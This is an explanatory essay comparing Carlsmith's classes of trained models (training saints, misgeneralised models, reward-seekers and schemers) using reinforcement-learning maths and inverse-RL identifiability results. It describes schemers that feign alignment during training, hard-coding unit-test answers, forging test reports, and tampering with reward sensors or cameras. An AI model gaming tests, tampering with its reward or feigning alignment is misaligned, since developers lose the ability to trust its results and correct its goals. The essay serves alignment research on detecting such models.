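# Training saints, misgeneralised non-training-gamers and reward-seekers: three ways a model can fit the same training reward

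## Reward, goals and the origin of the three classes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the score the reward. High reward at the end of training shows that the model has learned to act in ways the scoring favours, but not what it is trying to achieve. The model may value the thing that earns the reward, something else that accompanied that thing during training, or the reward itself.

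Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named these possibilities training saints, misgeneralised non-training-gamers ("misgeneralised models" for short) and reward-on-the-episode seekers, or reward-seekers. The names are useful mainly for predicting what a model will do after training. Two models can act almost identically while their developers are scoring them and then act very differently in use. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, gives this as a reason to distinguish between models' motives.

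Carlsmith uses words like "value" and "aim" for models that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a picture of the world. He does not think it innocuous to assume that a model has goals in this sense, and his scheme does not apply to a model without them.

### How training changes a model

A neural network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine its output for a given input. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) describes training as a loop. The model attempts an example of the task and receives a numerical score. The algorithm stochastic gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the score higher. As the loop repeats millions or billions of times, the model becomes more likely to take actions that scored well in similar situations and less likely to take ones that scored badly.

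Cotra's later essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), fills in the details with an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people at a computer. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in episodes that consist of timesteps: Alex observes something, acts, observes the result and sometimes receives a reward. At timestep *t*, training pushes Alex to increase the discounted sum of the rewards still to come before the episode ends at timestep *T*:

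$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_T$$

Each *r* is the reward at one timestep, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum excludes rewards after *T*.

The grader is the part of the system that scores an output. When Alex writes software, the grader might combine the code's speed, the bugs a compiler or human reviewer finds, and a human opinion of the style. When Alex plays a game, the grader might use the game's own score. Human evaluators can defer to such an automatic measure, much as a boss relies on sales figures when judging an employee.

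Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't specify what goal, if any, the model develops. Carlsmith notes that Turner and Ringer both made this point in 2022, and he therefore treats "training will produce a reward-seeker" as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

### What a model could be aiming at

The grader is one link in a longer chain. When a robot learns to make coffee, sensors record what it does, a human or a reward model (a second network that imitates human ratings) turns the record into a score, a computer stores the score, and gradient descent uses it to change the weights. Carlsmith calls the whole chain the reward process. During training its parts nearly always agree, so when the sensor data look good, the score and the stored number are both high.

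The specified goal is the thing outside the reward process that the process rewards. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the specified goal is collecting gold coins. Carlsmith's definition also covers hypothetical situations, provided that nobody tampers with the reward process. Without that condition, hacking the coin counter could count as the specified goal, because a model that did so could score well without collecting any coins. Carlsmith concedes that the line is blurry, and he doubts that a single privileged specified goal would survive much scrutiny, since the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the reward process.

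The intended goal is what the developers wanted, and it can differ from the specified goal. Cotra imagines a journalism model that earns approval when many people read its articles. The specified goal is then wide readership, but the developers presumably wanted accurate reporting that people would read. Such a model might learn to fabricate exciting stories.

A proxy goal is a goal that differs from the specified one but also leads to high reward in training. If coins were the only gold objects in the training environment, a model whose goal is to collect gold objects would collect the same objects as a model whose goal is to collect coins, and get the same reward.

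The episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training pressures the model to gain reward. If the model is rewarded for the coins it collects in a ten-minute window, the episode lasts ten minutes. The model could still come out of training wanting coins for all time, but consequences beyond the ten minutes never directly influenced the changes to its weights. Developers also use "episode" for any natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, and Carlsmith warns against assuming that such a unit is an episode in the first sense. In his example, an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If the episode is a day, training should teach the agent to take the 1. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whom he cites, found that simple agents learn this under a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities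 of actions directly. Under Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, agents could end up optimising across days even in a set-up meant to make them short-sighted. Working out how long an episode is therefore requires looking at how the training algorithm works.

Whether a model can aim at the reward process depends on its situational awareness, meaning how much it knows about being a model in training and how that training works. Cotra's 2022 essay treats this as a matter of degree. A video-game character has no situational awareness, while a dog may grasp that stealing food is safer when no human is looking. An associate at a law firm knows that their drinking at after-work happy hours will affect whether they make partner, and Cotra expected a model as capable as Alex to understand its own position at least that well. Carlsmith divides situational awareness into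 general knowledge of the world, including how machine learning works, and knowledge of the model's own place in it, such as which laboratory is training it and on what reward signal.

A model plays the training game when it understands the reward process and explicitly aims to do well by some part of it. It can value doing well either terminally, for its own sake, like an employee who likes getting good performance reviews, or instrumentally, as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews in order to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house.

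### The widget engineers

Carlsmith extends the office comparison to cover each kind of model. Several engineers work for a company that wants type-A widgets, and all of them get excellent reviews. The first is just trying to build type-A widgets. Her reviews are good because the reviewers reward type-A widgets, but she does not design with the review in mind. She corresponds to the training saint. The second is trying to build a somewhat different widget, close enough to type A that his work also rates highly. He corresponds to the misgeneralised model. The third wants a good review and builds whatever will get it. She corresponds to the reward-seeker if she wants the review for its own sake. If she wants it as a means to something else, she is playing the game instrumentally, and she corresponds to a schemer when that something else is power.

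As a tree, the scheme looks like this:

- Does the model aim at the reward process?
  - **Yes.** It plays the training game. Why?
    - It values doing well by some part of that process for its own sake: **reward-seeker**.
    - Doing well is a means to power later: **schemer**.
  - **No.** Does it pursue the specified goal?
    - Yes: **training saint**.
    - No, it pursues a proxy goal: **misgeneralised non-training-gamer**.

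Carlsmith himself points out a gap in the tree. A model might seek reward because it wants its designers to get raises. That motive is instrumental but has nothing to do with power, so it fits no branch. The reward-seeker's branch covers only models that want reward within the episode. A model that wants as much reward as possible over all time is not a reward-seeker, and it counts as a schemer if that wish leads it to play the training game in order to gain power. Reward-seekers also differ in which part of the reward process they value. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, places them in a wider family of models that aim to do well under training's selection, through reward or something close to it.

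Schemers need a longer explanation, because it is less obvious why a model with an unrelated goal would try to score well. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard toy case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A robot on a three-by-three grid runs its task five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible, and its weights can change only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, training turns it into a robot that wants A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its goal alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three runs. The robot therefore reaches B more often if it behaves during training as though it wanted A. This works only if its goal extends past the weight updates, it knows roughly what training selects for, and it expects the threat of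 modification to end. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that fairly standard training of a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model would produce a substantial degree of scheming. He says he pulled the number from his gut.

### From 2019 to 2023

The robot comes from an earlier scheme by Hubinger and colleagues. They considered models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, and compared that objective with the "base objective", which training optimises. They called a model pseudo-aligned if the two matched on the training data but not in general. They then identified three ways a model could come to behave optimally by the base objective after long and varied training. In an internally aligned model, training has built the base objective into the model's own objective. A corrigibly aligned model has learned about the base objective as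 a fact about the world, and its own objective points to that knowledge. A deceptively aligned model has the same knowledge but a different objective, and serves the base objective only as a means to its own. Carlsmith dropped the division between internal and corrigible alignment because he could not see a clear difference between a "direct representation" of a goal and a "pointer" to it.

Cotra started from familiar human motives, using an analogy. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child devises. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who have their own plans for the money. All three types can pass the trials. Hubinger adopted these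 types in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* and equated the schemers with his deceptively aligned models.

Cotra's 2022 essay added the phrase "playing the training game". Alex, the essay's hypothetical model, plays it by making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to researchers at Magma, the company training it, while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that conflicts with looking desirable.

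| | Pursues what training rewards | Pursues a proxy without gaming | Aims at reward or approval | Performs well for a later end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | internally or corrigibly aligned | pseudo-aligned, if not deceptive | no separate class | deceptively aligned |
| Cotra (2021) | saint, if the reward matches what people want | no separate class | sycophant | schemer |
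| Carlsmith (2023) | training saint | misgeneralised non-training-gamer | reward-seeker | schemer |

Cotra's saint has exactly the goals that people would like it to have, whereas Carlsmith's training saint pursues the goal the developers specified, even if they specified the wrong one. Carlsmith also treats the model with a proxy goal and no strategy as a separate class. In Cotra's account, that model appears only as a stage on the way to scheming. Her example is a drug-design model that becomes curious about physics and chemistry, later works out that it is in training, and then starts to hide its curiosity.

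His main change was to separate aiming at the specified goal from aiming at the reward process. He notes that Cotra's definition of the training game does not clearly separate them, and he thinks the distinction matters for two reasons. First, always treating reward as the specified goal makes it impossible to describe success at outer alignment, the task of making the reward process reward the right thing. Second, the two aims lead to different behavior, because a model that cares about the reward process will exploit its flaws, unlike one that cares about a specified goal such as gold coins.

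The specified goal is harder to separate from the reward process when a model is trained on human approval than when it is trained to collect coins. Carlsmith complained that Hubinger's scheme had no obvious room for reward-seekers. Hubinger replied, in comments Carlsmith prints, that he cared most about training on human approval, and that a model whose goal points to human approval is the most plausible reward-maximiser. On that reading, approval is both the specified goal and part of the reward process, so the saint and the reward-seeker are the same model. Carlsmith answered that the specified goal is better understood as whatever the humans are approving of, such as helpfulness or honesty. This keeps the two classes distinct, but it relies on the same boundary around the reward process that he admits is blurry.

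## Why the same reward fits three different goals

Human approval may blur the line between the specified goal and the reward process, but gold coins and the machinery that counts them are plainly different things. Even so, training reward cannot show which of them a model wants. The argument for this has two premises:

1. The reward for an episode depends on what the model does, whatever its reason for doing it.
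2. In training, the goals of the training saint, the misgeneralised model and the reward-seeker all recommend the same behaviour.

It follows that the three models earn the same reward, so the reward gives no ground for ranking their goals.

Reward almost always depends only on behaviour, because graders score a model's outputs, such as a file of code or a count of coins. Written reasoning is also an output, so if the grader reads it, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. A grader that scored the network's internal activations would be an exception.

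The three goals lead to the same behaviour only if the proxy goal coincides with the specified goal throughout training and the reward-seeker knows enough about the grader to predict its judgements. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model seeking the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They use "reward-seeking" broadly, to include wanting reward as a means to something else. If the grader rewards something unintended, the two models behave differently, and the reward favours the reward-seeker.

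Three goals can earn equal reward without being equally likely to emerge from training, because one may be simpler for the network to represent or closer to what the network has already learned.

### What the training update contains

The formula for a basic policy-gradient algorithm makes the argument concrete. The algorithm has the model play *N* episodes and then shifts its weights in the direction

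$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(\tau_i)-b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. Each gradient term points in the direction that would increase the probability of an action the model took. R(τ_i) is the total reward of episode *i*, and *b* is a baseline, here the average reward over the *N* episodes. The difference R(τ_i) − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the episode went than usual. The update makes the episode's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

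Suppose that every episode earns 10. The baseline is then 10, every advantage is 0, and the update is zero, whatever the model did and whatever it wanted. Removing the baseline would not change the average result. If every possible episode earns the same reward *c*, the expected update is

$$\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,c\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

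because the probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 however the weights change. Individual batches would jostle the weights, but in no consistent direction.

The formula has no term for the model's goal. A goal can still matter indirectly, because the gradient terms depend on the weights, and two models that act alike may have different weights. The same rewards can therefore change the two models differently, as long as episodes still vary in reward. If one episode yields eight coins and another six, the algorithm strengthens whatever in the network produced the extra two, which could be a goal of getting coins, gold or reward. Once every episode earns the maximum, the reward no longer corrects the model.

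### Ten steps and some gold coins

This example uses Carlsmith's gold coins with invented numbers. An episode lasts 10 steps, and collecting a gold coin takes one step and gives a reward of 1. In training, coins are the only gold objects. The saint values gold coins, the misgeneralised model values any gold object, and the reward-seeker values the reward for the episode. All three know their surroundings and pursue their goals without mistakes.

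| Situation | Saint | Misgeneralised model | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (a) A coin costs two steps; an unrewarded gold cupcake costs one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (b) Three steps reach a counter that fixes the episode's reward at 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| (c) The model credibly learns that only silver coins now pay; 10 gold and 10 silver coins cost one step each | 0 | 0 | 10 |
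| (d) There is no reward process | no score; carries on collecting coins | no score; carries on collecting gold | no score; behaviour undetermined |

In (a), a model can collect either five coins or ten cupcakes in ten steps. The saint and the reward-seeker both take the coins, while the misgeneralised model takes the cupcakes and earns no reward. In (b), going to the counter would leave the saint with three fewer coins, so it stays away. The misgeneralised model also stays away, but the reward-seeker goes straight there, and nothing it does in the remaining seven steps affects its reward. In (c), the saint and the misgeneralised model keep collecting gold, which no longer earns reward, while the reward-seeker switches to silver. In (d), the reward-seeker's goal gives it no reason to prefer any action over another.

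Situation (a) therefore separates the misgeneralised model from the other two, and (b) and (c) each separate the reward-seeker. No single variation separates all three models, but a developer could combine two variations to do so. If coins take two steps, cupcakes take one and the counter is also within reach, the scores are 5, 0 and 100.

Training on these situations has very different effects. If one model behaves like the saint in a third of its episodes, the misgeneralised model in another third and the reward-seeker in the rest, the average reward in (a) is 3⅓. The advantages are then +1⅔, −3⅓ and +1⅔ respectively, so training suppresses the cupcake-collecting. In (b) the average is 40, and the advantages are −30, −30 and +60. In (c) the advantages are −3⅓, −3⅓ and +6⅔. The reward-seeker can be identified in (b) and (c) because it gets more reward than the others, so training on those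 situations as they stand would strengthen reward-seeking.

In situation (c), a model that wants to do what its developers want might also switch, because it might take the news about silver as evidence of their wishes. For this reason, when Højmark and colleagues ran a real test of this type on language models, they made the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers.

### What a full record of behaviour reveals

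A developer could ignore the score and study everything the model did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to maximise, and theorems from this field show how much such a study can reveal. Researchers in the field call what the agent is trying to maximise a reward function. Because this corresponds to a model's goal, not to the score that developers give in training, "objective" is a less confusing word.

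Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which objectives fit a given policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state. Suppose that the environment has finitely many states, that the observer knows how each action moves the agent between them, and that the agent always takes the action labelled *a*₁. Let *R* list how much the objective values each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

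$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0$$

*P_a* is the table of probabilities for moving between states under action *a*, and γ discounts later rewards. The product of the inverse matrix and *R* gives the long-run value of starting in each state and following the policy. The first bracket compares where *a*₁ leads with where *a* leads. The condition therefore means the agent could not gain by switching actions in any state.

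An objective that is zero everywhere satisfies the condition for every policy, because it makes all actions equally good. Many less trivial objectives usually satisfy it too. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the objective under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this adds no evidence about what the agent wants. Their theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that its objective depends only on the state.

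An observer learns more from an agent that sometimes takes inferior actions, because the frequencies show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise their objective plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ. They assumed that the observer knows λ, the discount rate, the environment and the exact probability π̄(a|s) of every action. Even then, one can choose any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, and exactly one objective

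$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

will produce the observed policy with *v* as the long-run value of each state. 𝒯 is the probability of reaching state *s′*. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions, the objective consists of *nk* numbers, the policy supplies *n*(*k* − 1) independent ones, and *n* remain free. The observer cannot tell how much of an action's appeal lies in its immediate payoff and how much in where it leads. The distinction between terminal and instrumental value raises a similar difficulty.

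Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what different kinds of data leave open. Suppose that an observer sees an optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An objective *R*₂ fits this policy as well as the true objective *R*₁ does whenever some function Ψ satisfies

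$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under *R*₁. *S′* is the state that the action leads to, and Ψ acts as the long-run value under the new objective. In plain terms, the policy reveals which actions are best in each state and nothing else about the objective.

An observer who sees only episodes learns even less. Skalse and colleagues proved that an agent's objective is effectively unconstrained in states the agent never visits, except that it can't make leaving the visited states attractive. Since the training environment has no cupcakes, we can't tell from a model's behaviour there how much it values them. A counter within reach during training would be informative even if the model ignored it, because a well-informed reward-seeker would have gone there. The tie in the example therefore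 holds only if the counter is out of reach, or unknown to the model, until training is over.

Another of their theorems covers an objective inferred in one environment and used in another, where some actions have different consequences. For any choice of expected values where the consequences differ, some objective takes those values there and explains the training behaviour just as well. The theorem requires objectives that can depend on the state an action leads to, as well as on the action and the state before it. The whole paper assumes finite, fully observable environments, unlimited data and a known rule that links the objective to behaviour.

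Skalse and colleagues also proved that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. The underdetermination argument has the same form, since a score computed from training behaviour cannot separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity does no harm when every remaining candidate gives the same result in use. The ambiguity between the three classes therefore matters only off the training distribution.

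All these results assume that the observer knows how competently the agent pursues its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represented an agent as an objective *R* and a planner *p*, which turns objectives into policies. For any policy π and any objective *R*, there is a planner such that *p*(*R*) = π, because a planner can output π whatever the objective is.

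One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the objective, and found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

- The agent has no preferences and follows a fixed habit.
- It greedily maximises an objective that consists of taking the very actions it takes.
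- It greedily minimises the opposite of that objective.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the agent has the opposite objective and chooses the actions that serve it worst. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. The proofs assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly and that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The further claim that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about human bias. The paper concludes that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and cannot get them from observation alone.

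Their subject was human preferences, but the same difficulty applies to the coins. A model that collects cupcakes in (a) might value gold in general, or it might value coins and mistake cupcakes for them. In the table, the models are assumed to make no mistakes, which rules out the second possibility, but a developer cannot assume this about a real network.

### Would wider training data break the tie?

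One could object that the ambiguity comes from narrow data, and that a model with the wrong goal would eventually lose reward if developers trained it in enough different situations.

Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this objection its best formal support. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also put a smaller value on *y*, a square on one of those routes. Moving the walls settles the question. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, the agent chooses *y* over *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4.

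Amin and Singh also proved that an experimenter who can choose how every action moves the agent can recover its objective to any desired precision, apart from the unit and the zero point. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter can work out how much the agent values that state from the odds at which it becomes indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that it does not value all states equally. Amin and Singh considered complete control over an agent's environment unrealistic.

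Wider training data works against proxy goals. If developers add (a) to training, the misgeneralised model scores 0 when it could have scored 5, and the update pushes it away from cupcakes. But to know to add (a), developers first have to think of cupcakes as a possible goal. Any training set leaves some situations out, and Skalse and colleagues showed that behaviour in training is almost no evidence of what the model values in those situations.

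Reward-seekers pose a different problem, because the experimenter in Amin and Singh's theorem only observes the agent's choices, whereas training rewards them. To expose a reward-seeker, a developer has to make the model choose between reward and gold coins. If that choice is part of training, the update strengthens whichever behaviour earned the reward.

Suppose the developers discover the counter in (b) and give a score of 0 to any model that touches it. A reward-seeker that knows about the rule collects ten coins, and all three models score 10 again. A reward-seeker that doesn't know about it loses one episode's reward and may learn the rule. Rewarding models for ignoring reward fails in the same way, since a reward-seeker that understands the grader will act as though it ignored reward.

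Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalise the strategy behind its behaviour. They also suggest that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may change its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings, but not its preferences. As preliminary support, they cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

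This reply to the objection is strongest when the reward-seeker predicts the grader perfectly. Real models misjudge graders, and a varied training set would give them many chances to do so. Each mistake lowers the model's reward, and training then corrects the model. The correction might make it better at predicting the grader, or might move it towards wanting what the developers are trying to reward. Both changes would raise the score, so we can't tell from the score which one happened.

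Developers can also use (b) or (c) purely as a test and keep the result out of training, so that they don't reinforce the behaviour the test reveals. The model's choice is evidence about its goal as long as the model believes the offer and does not change its answer because it suspects a test.

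## Training saints: models that pursue what is rewarded

Developers can interpret a model's choice in such a test only if they know what each class of model would do. For a training saint, they need to know the specified goal. That goal looks obvious in the gold coin example, but it is much less obvious for writing software or answering questions, which are the tasks developers actually train models to do.

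### The definition

A training saint terminally values the specified goal and does not aim at the reward process. Carlsmith's rough test for the first property is whether the model would get high reward in a wide variety of circumstances, provided that nobody tampers with the reward process. A model that wants gold in general would fail this test, as the cupcake example showed.

A reward-seeker would get high reward in many circumstances, as would a schemer that still had reason to perform well. Such reward alone therefore does not make a model a training saint. Carlsmith calls excluding the schemers' goals an additional challenge, which is why the definition also requires that the model not aim at the reward process.

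Carlsmith gives no formula, but his idea of a specified goal can be put in symbols. Let *s* be a situation, *o*(*s*) what the sensors record in it, and *R*(*o*(*s*)) the reward that follows. Let *U* be the set of situations in which nobody has tampered with the reward process. A candidate for the specified goal is then a property *G* such that

$$R(o(s))\ \text{is high}\iff G(s)\qquad\text{for every } s\in U$$

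*U* includes situations that never came up in training, such as those with cupcakes or silver coins.

Even someone who knew the reward in all of them would have more than one candidate goal. "There are many gold coins" and "the counter shows a high number" both fit the condition, because they agree whenever nobody interferes with the counter. A model that values the number on the counter is a reward-seeker, and Carlsmith excludes that candidate by requiring the specified goal to be something other than the reward process. Under his definition, where the reward process begins therefore determines both which goals are eligible and what counts as tampering. He starts the process at the sensors if there are any, and otherwise at some "hazy point" where observation or evaluation has clearly begun.

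### Coins under a camera

Suppose a camera above a tray counts round, gold-coloured objects, and the model finds some brass discs. If it puts them on the tray, the camera counts them as it would count coins, and the model gets the same reward. Is this tampering?

If the reward process begins at the camera, putting brass discs on the tray does not interfere with it, because the tray is part of the outside world and the camera is working as its makers built it. The brass discs then belong in *U*, so the specified goal is gold-coloured discs on the tray, and a saint will collect brass whenever brass is easier to find. A developer who insists that the specified goal is gold coins has to exclude the discs from *U* by treating them as an attack on the camera. If there was no brass in training, both versions of the specified goal fit everything that happened during training.

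Now suppose the model slides a photograph of a full tray under the lens. Most people would call this tampering, yet the photograph, like the discs, is just an object in front of a working camera. It is hard to state a principle that allows the discs but forbids the photograph.

Better cameras would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (Gao, 2022), a post that Carlsmith draws on for his boundary, attributes the problem to incomplete observation. If two states of the world produce the same sensor readings, they receive the same reward. Gao considers this unavoidable when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Another post, *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, adds that the sensors, the reward function and the learning algorithm are also parts of that world, so strategies for interfering with them exist, though training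 may not find them.

### Code that passes its tests

Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected answers. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. A model that can see or guess the tests can hard-code the answers by writing a program that looks them up. The program earns full reward but is useless on any other input.

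Read literally, Carlsmith's definition makes the specified goal "code that passes these tests". The tests ran as written and nobody altered the result, so the hard-coded program lies within *U*. A saint with this goal is indifferent between a correct program and a hard-coded one, and it will hard-code when that is easier or more likely to work. Making "correct code" the specified goal requires a different view of what counts as tampering.

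| What counts as tampering | Specified goal | What a saint does when it cannot solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests or forging the test report | Code that passes these tests | Hard-codes the answers |
| Editing, forging and also hard-coding | Correct code | Submits its best honest attempt |
| Only changing the stored score | A test report that shows a pass | Hard-codes, edits the tests or forges the report |

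The word "saint" does not fit the last row. A model that wants a report showing a pass, and will forge one, is effectively a reward-seeker. If the reward process begins late enough, training saints and reward-seekers become the same class.

A model that can read its tests can hard-code whichever ones the developers write, so considering other tests they might have written does not show that training rewards "correct code". The environment also limits what we can plausibly say is rewarded. One of the coding tasks that Højmark and colleagues use adds an impossible test to every problem, so no honest program can pass. If developers trained a model on such tasks, correct code would never earn the reward, so it would be odd to call it what the process rewards.

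On the literal reading, a model that aims to write correct code counts as misgeneralised, even though its goal is exactly what its developers want. It loses reward wherever hard-coding would have earned it, so its goal is a proxy goal. The literal reading is still better for prediction, because it describes what training reinforces, which is not always the correct code that the developers hoped to reinforce.

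### The dispute over human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human ratings supply the reward. Hubinger treats approval as the likely target of a model trained this way, while Carlsmith takes the specified goal to be whatever the raters approve of. In comments to Carlsmith, Hubinger said he was comparing the schemer with the approval-seeking model, which he also calls a sycophant. He left out the saint because including it would have raised the question of whether the intended goal is simpler than the specified one, which he usually prefers not to discuss.

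Carlsmith illustrates his own view with a near-perfect process that rewards a model exactly to the degree that it is helpful, harmless and honest. Having those three qualities is then the specified goal, and the reward process is the machinery that assesses it.

This works because the raters in the example hardly ever make mistakes. Carlsmith also quotes a less favourable case from Piper (2023), in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could give a warm, simple yes, or it could say that it wants many things, including some that do not help humans and some that it cannot put into words. A rater would plausibly prefer the warm answer even if the other were truer. Nobody has tampered with the reward process, so on a literal reading it rewards answers that raters find reassuring, and honesty is not the specified goal.

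Carlsmith's position therefore fits cases where raters are reliable, and Hubinger's fits better as raters become less reliable, because valuing "answers that raters like" is very close to valuing approval. Even then, a model that values reassuring answers will keep giving them to a rater who dislikes them, while a model that values approval will change its tone.

The two also disagreed about Hubinger's division between representing a goal directly and pointing to it. Hubinger illustrates it with Jesus Christ, who simply values what God values, and Martin Luther, who values whatever the Bible tells him to do. For the coins, the contrast would be between valuing gold coins and valuing whatever training rewards. Carlsmith objected that gold coins are also part of a model's picture of the world, so a model could "point" to them too. Hubinger answered that he thinks goals are nearly always pointers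 to concepts, and that he includes the direct case mainly for teaching, because many people assume goals are represented that way. Carlsmith still found it unclear what a direct representation is.

He seems right about representation, but the Luther example does identify a difference in what the model values. A model that values whatever training rewards has to work out what that is. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. After a large reward, the agent may conclude that something in the world satisfied the people who sent it, or that they were satisfied by the reward being sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, and an agent that draws it has a reason to take control of its own reward. A model that simply values gold coins doesn't have to work out what its goal is. If real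 models resemble the idealised agent, a saint that defers to its training would therefore be more likely to drift into reward-seeking than one whose goal is fixed.

### Saints with the wrong goal

A saint faithfully pursues the specified goal, even when it differs from the one the developers intended. *Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over. The post compares this with Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. Both came from a search for new ways to score, and Move 37 was welcome only because the developers wanted AlphaGo to win. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes specification gaming as the result of matching a system's desires *too* closely to its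 reward function, and asks whether developers could simply stop updating the desires at some point.

A model that holds the intended goal does worse in training. Suppose a coding model faces ten problems worth one point each and can solve six honestly. It scores 6 if it sticks to honest attempts, and 10 if it behaves like a test-passing saint and hard-codes answers to the other four. If it does each in half of its episodes, the average score is 8 and the advantages (score minus average) are −2 for honest attempts and +2 for hard-coding, so the update suppresses the behaviour the developers wanted. Some training methods try to make rewarded behaviour match intended behaviour again, with mixed results.

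A wrong specification does not guarantee a misaligned model. Carlsmith credits Turner (2022) with observing that a model may fail to learn the specified goal and learn a better one instead. The honest programmer in the example is such a model, and it is most likely to survive training that offers few chances to hard-code.

Cotra's saint cannot go wrong in this way, because she defines it by what people would want. Nor can the "intent-aligned" model that Højmark and colleagues contrast with reward-seekers, because it bases its behaviour on what the developer intends. Suppose a company's managers announce that they now prefer explicit loops to a more compact way of writing the same code, and the unit tests accept both. The intent-aligned model switches to loops. A training saint that values passing tests has no reason to switch, whether the preference is the managers' or the grader's, because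 both styles pass. A model that ignores the grader's preferences is therefore not necessarily trying to do what its developers want.

### Saints off the training distribution

Outside training, a saint keeps pursuing the specified goal, whether or not anyone is scoring it. How well it does depends on its competence.

A training saint also doesn't value the score for its own sake. In the comments on Gao's post, one reader considers a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera records a piece of trash. A robot that wants reward may destroy the camera. A robot that judges plans by how much trash they would leave will reject that plan, because it would clean less without a camera. The reader thought this solved the problem, as long as the AI evaluates plans with a model of the world. Another replied that it depends on what the AI values, because such an AI could still place a high value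 on states in which it has tampered with its reward. This reply seems correct, since the example explains why a saint would leave the camera alone but doesn't show that building a planner produces a saint.

The second commenter also noted that tampering with the source of reward is an excellent way for an agent to preserve its current values. Carlsmith's example of a saint has no reason to preserve its values, because it wants gold coins *on the episode* and does not care what training later does to its weights. A model that wants gold coins for all time does have a reason. It might interfere with the process that could change its goal, or it might seek high reward to protect that goal and gain power to pursue it later, which would make it a schemer.

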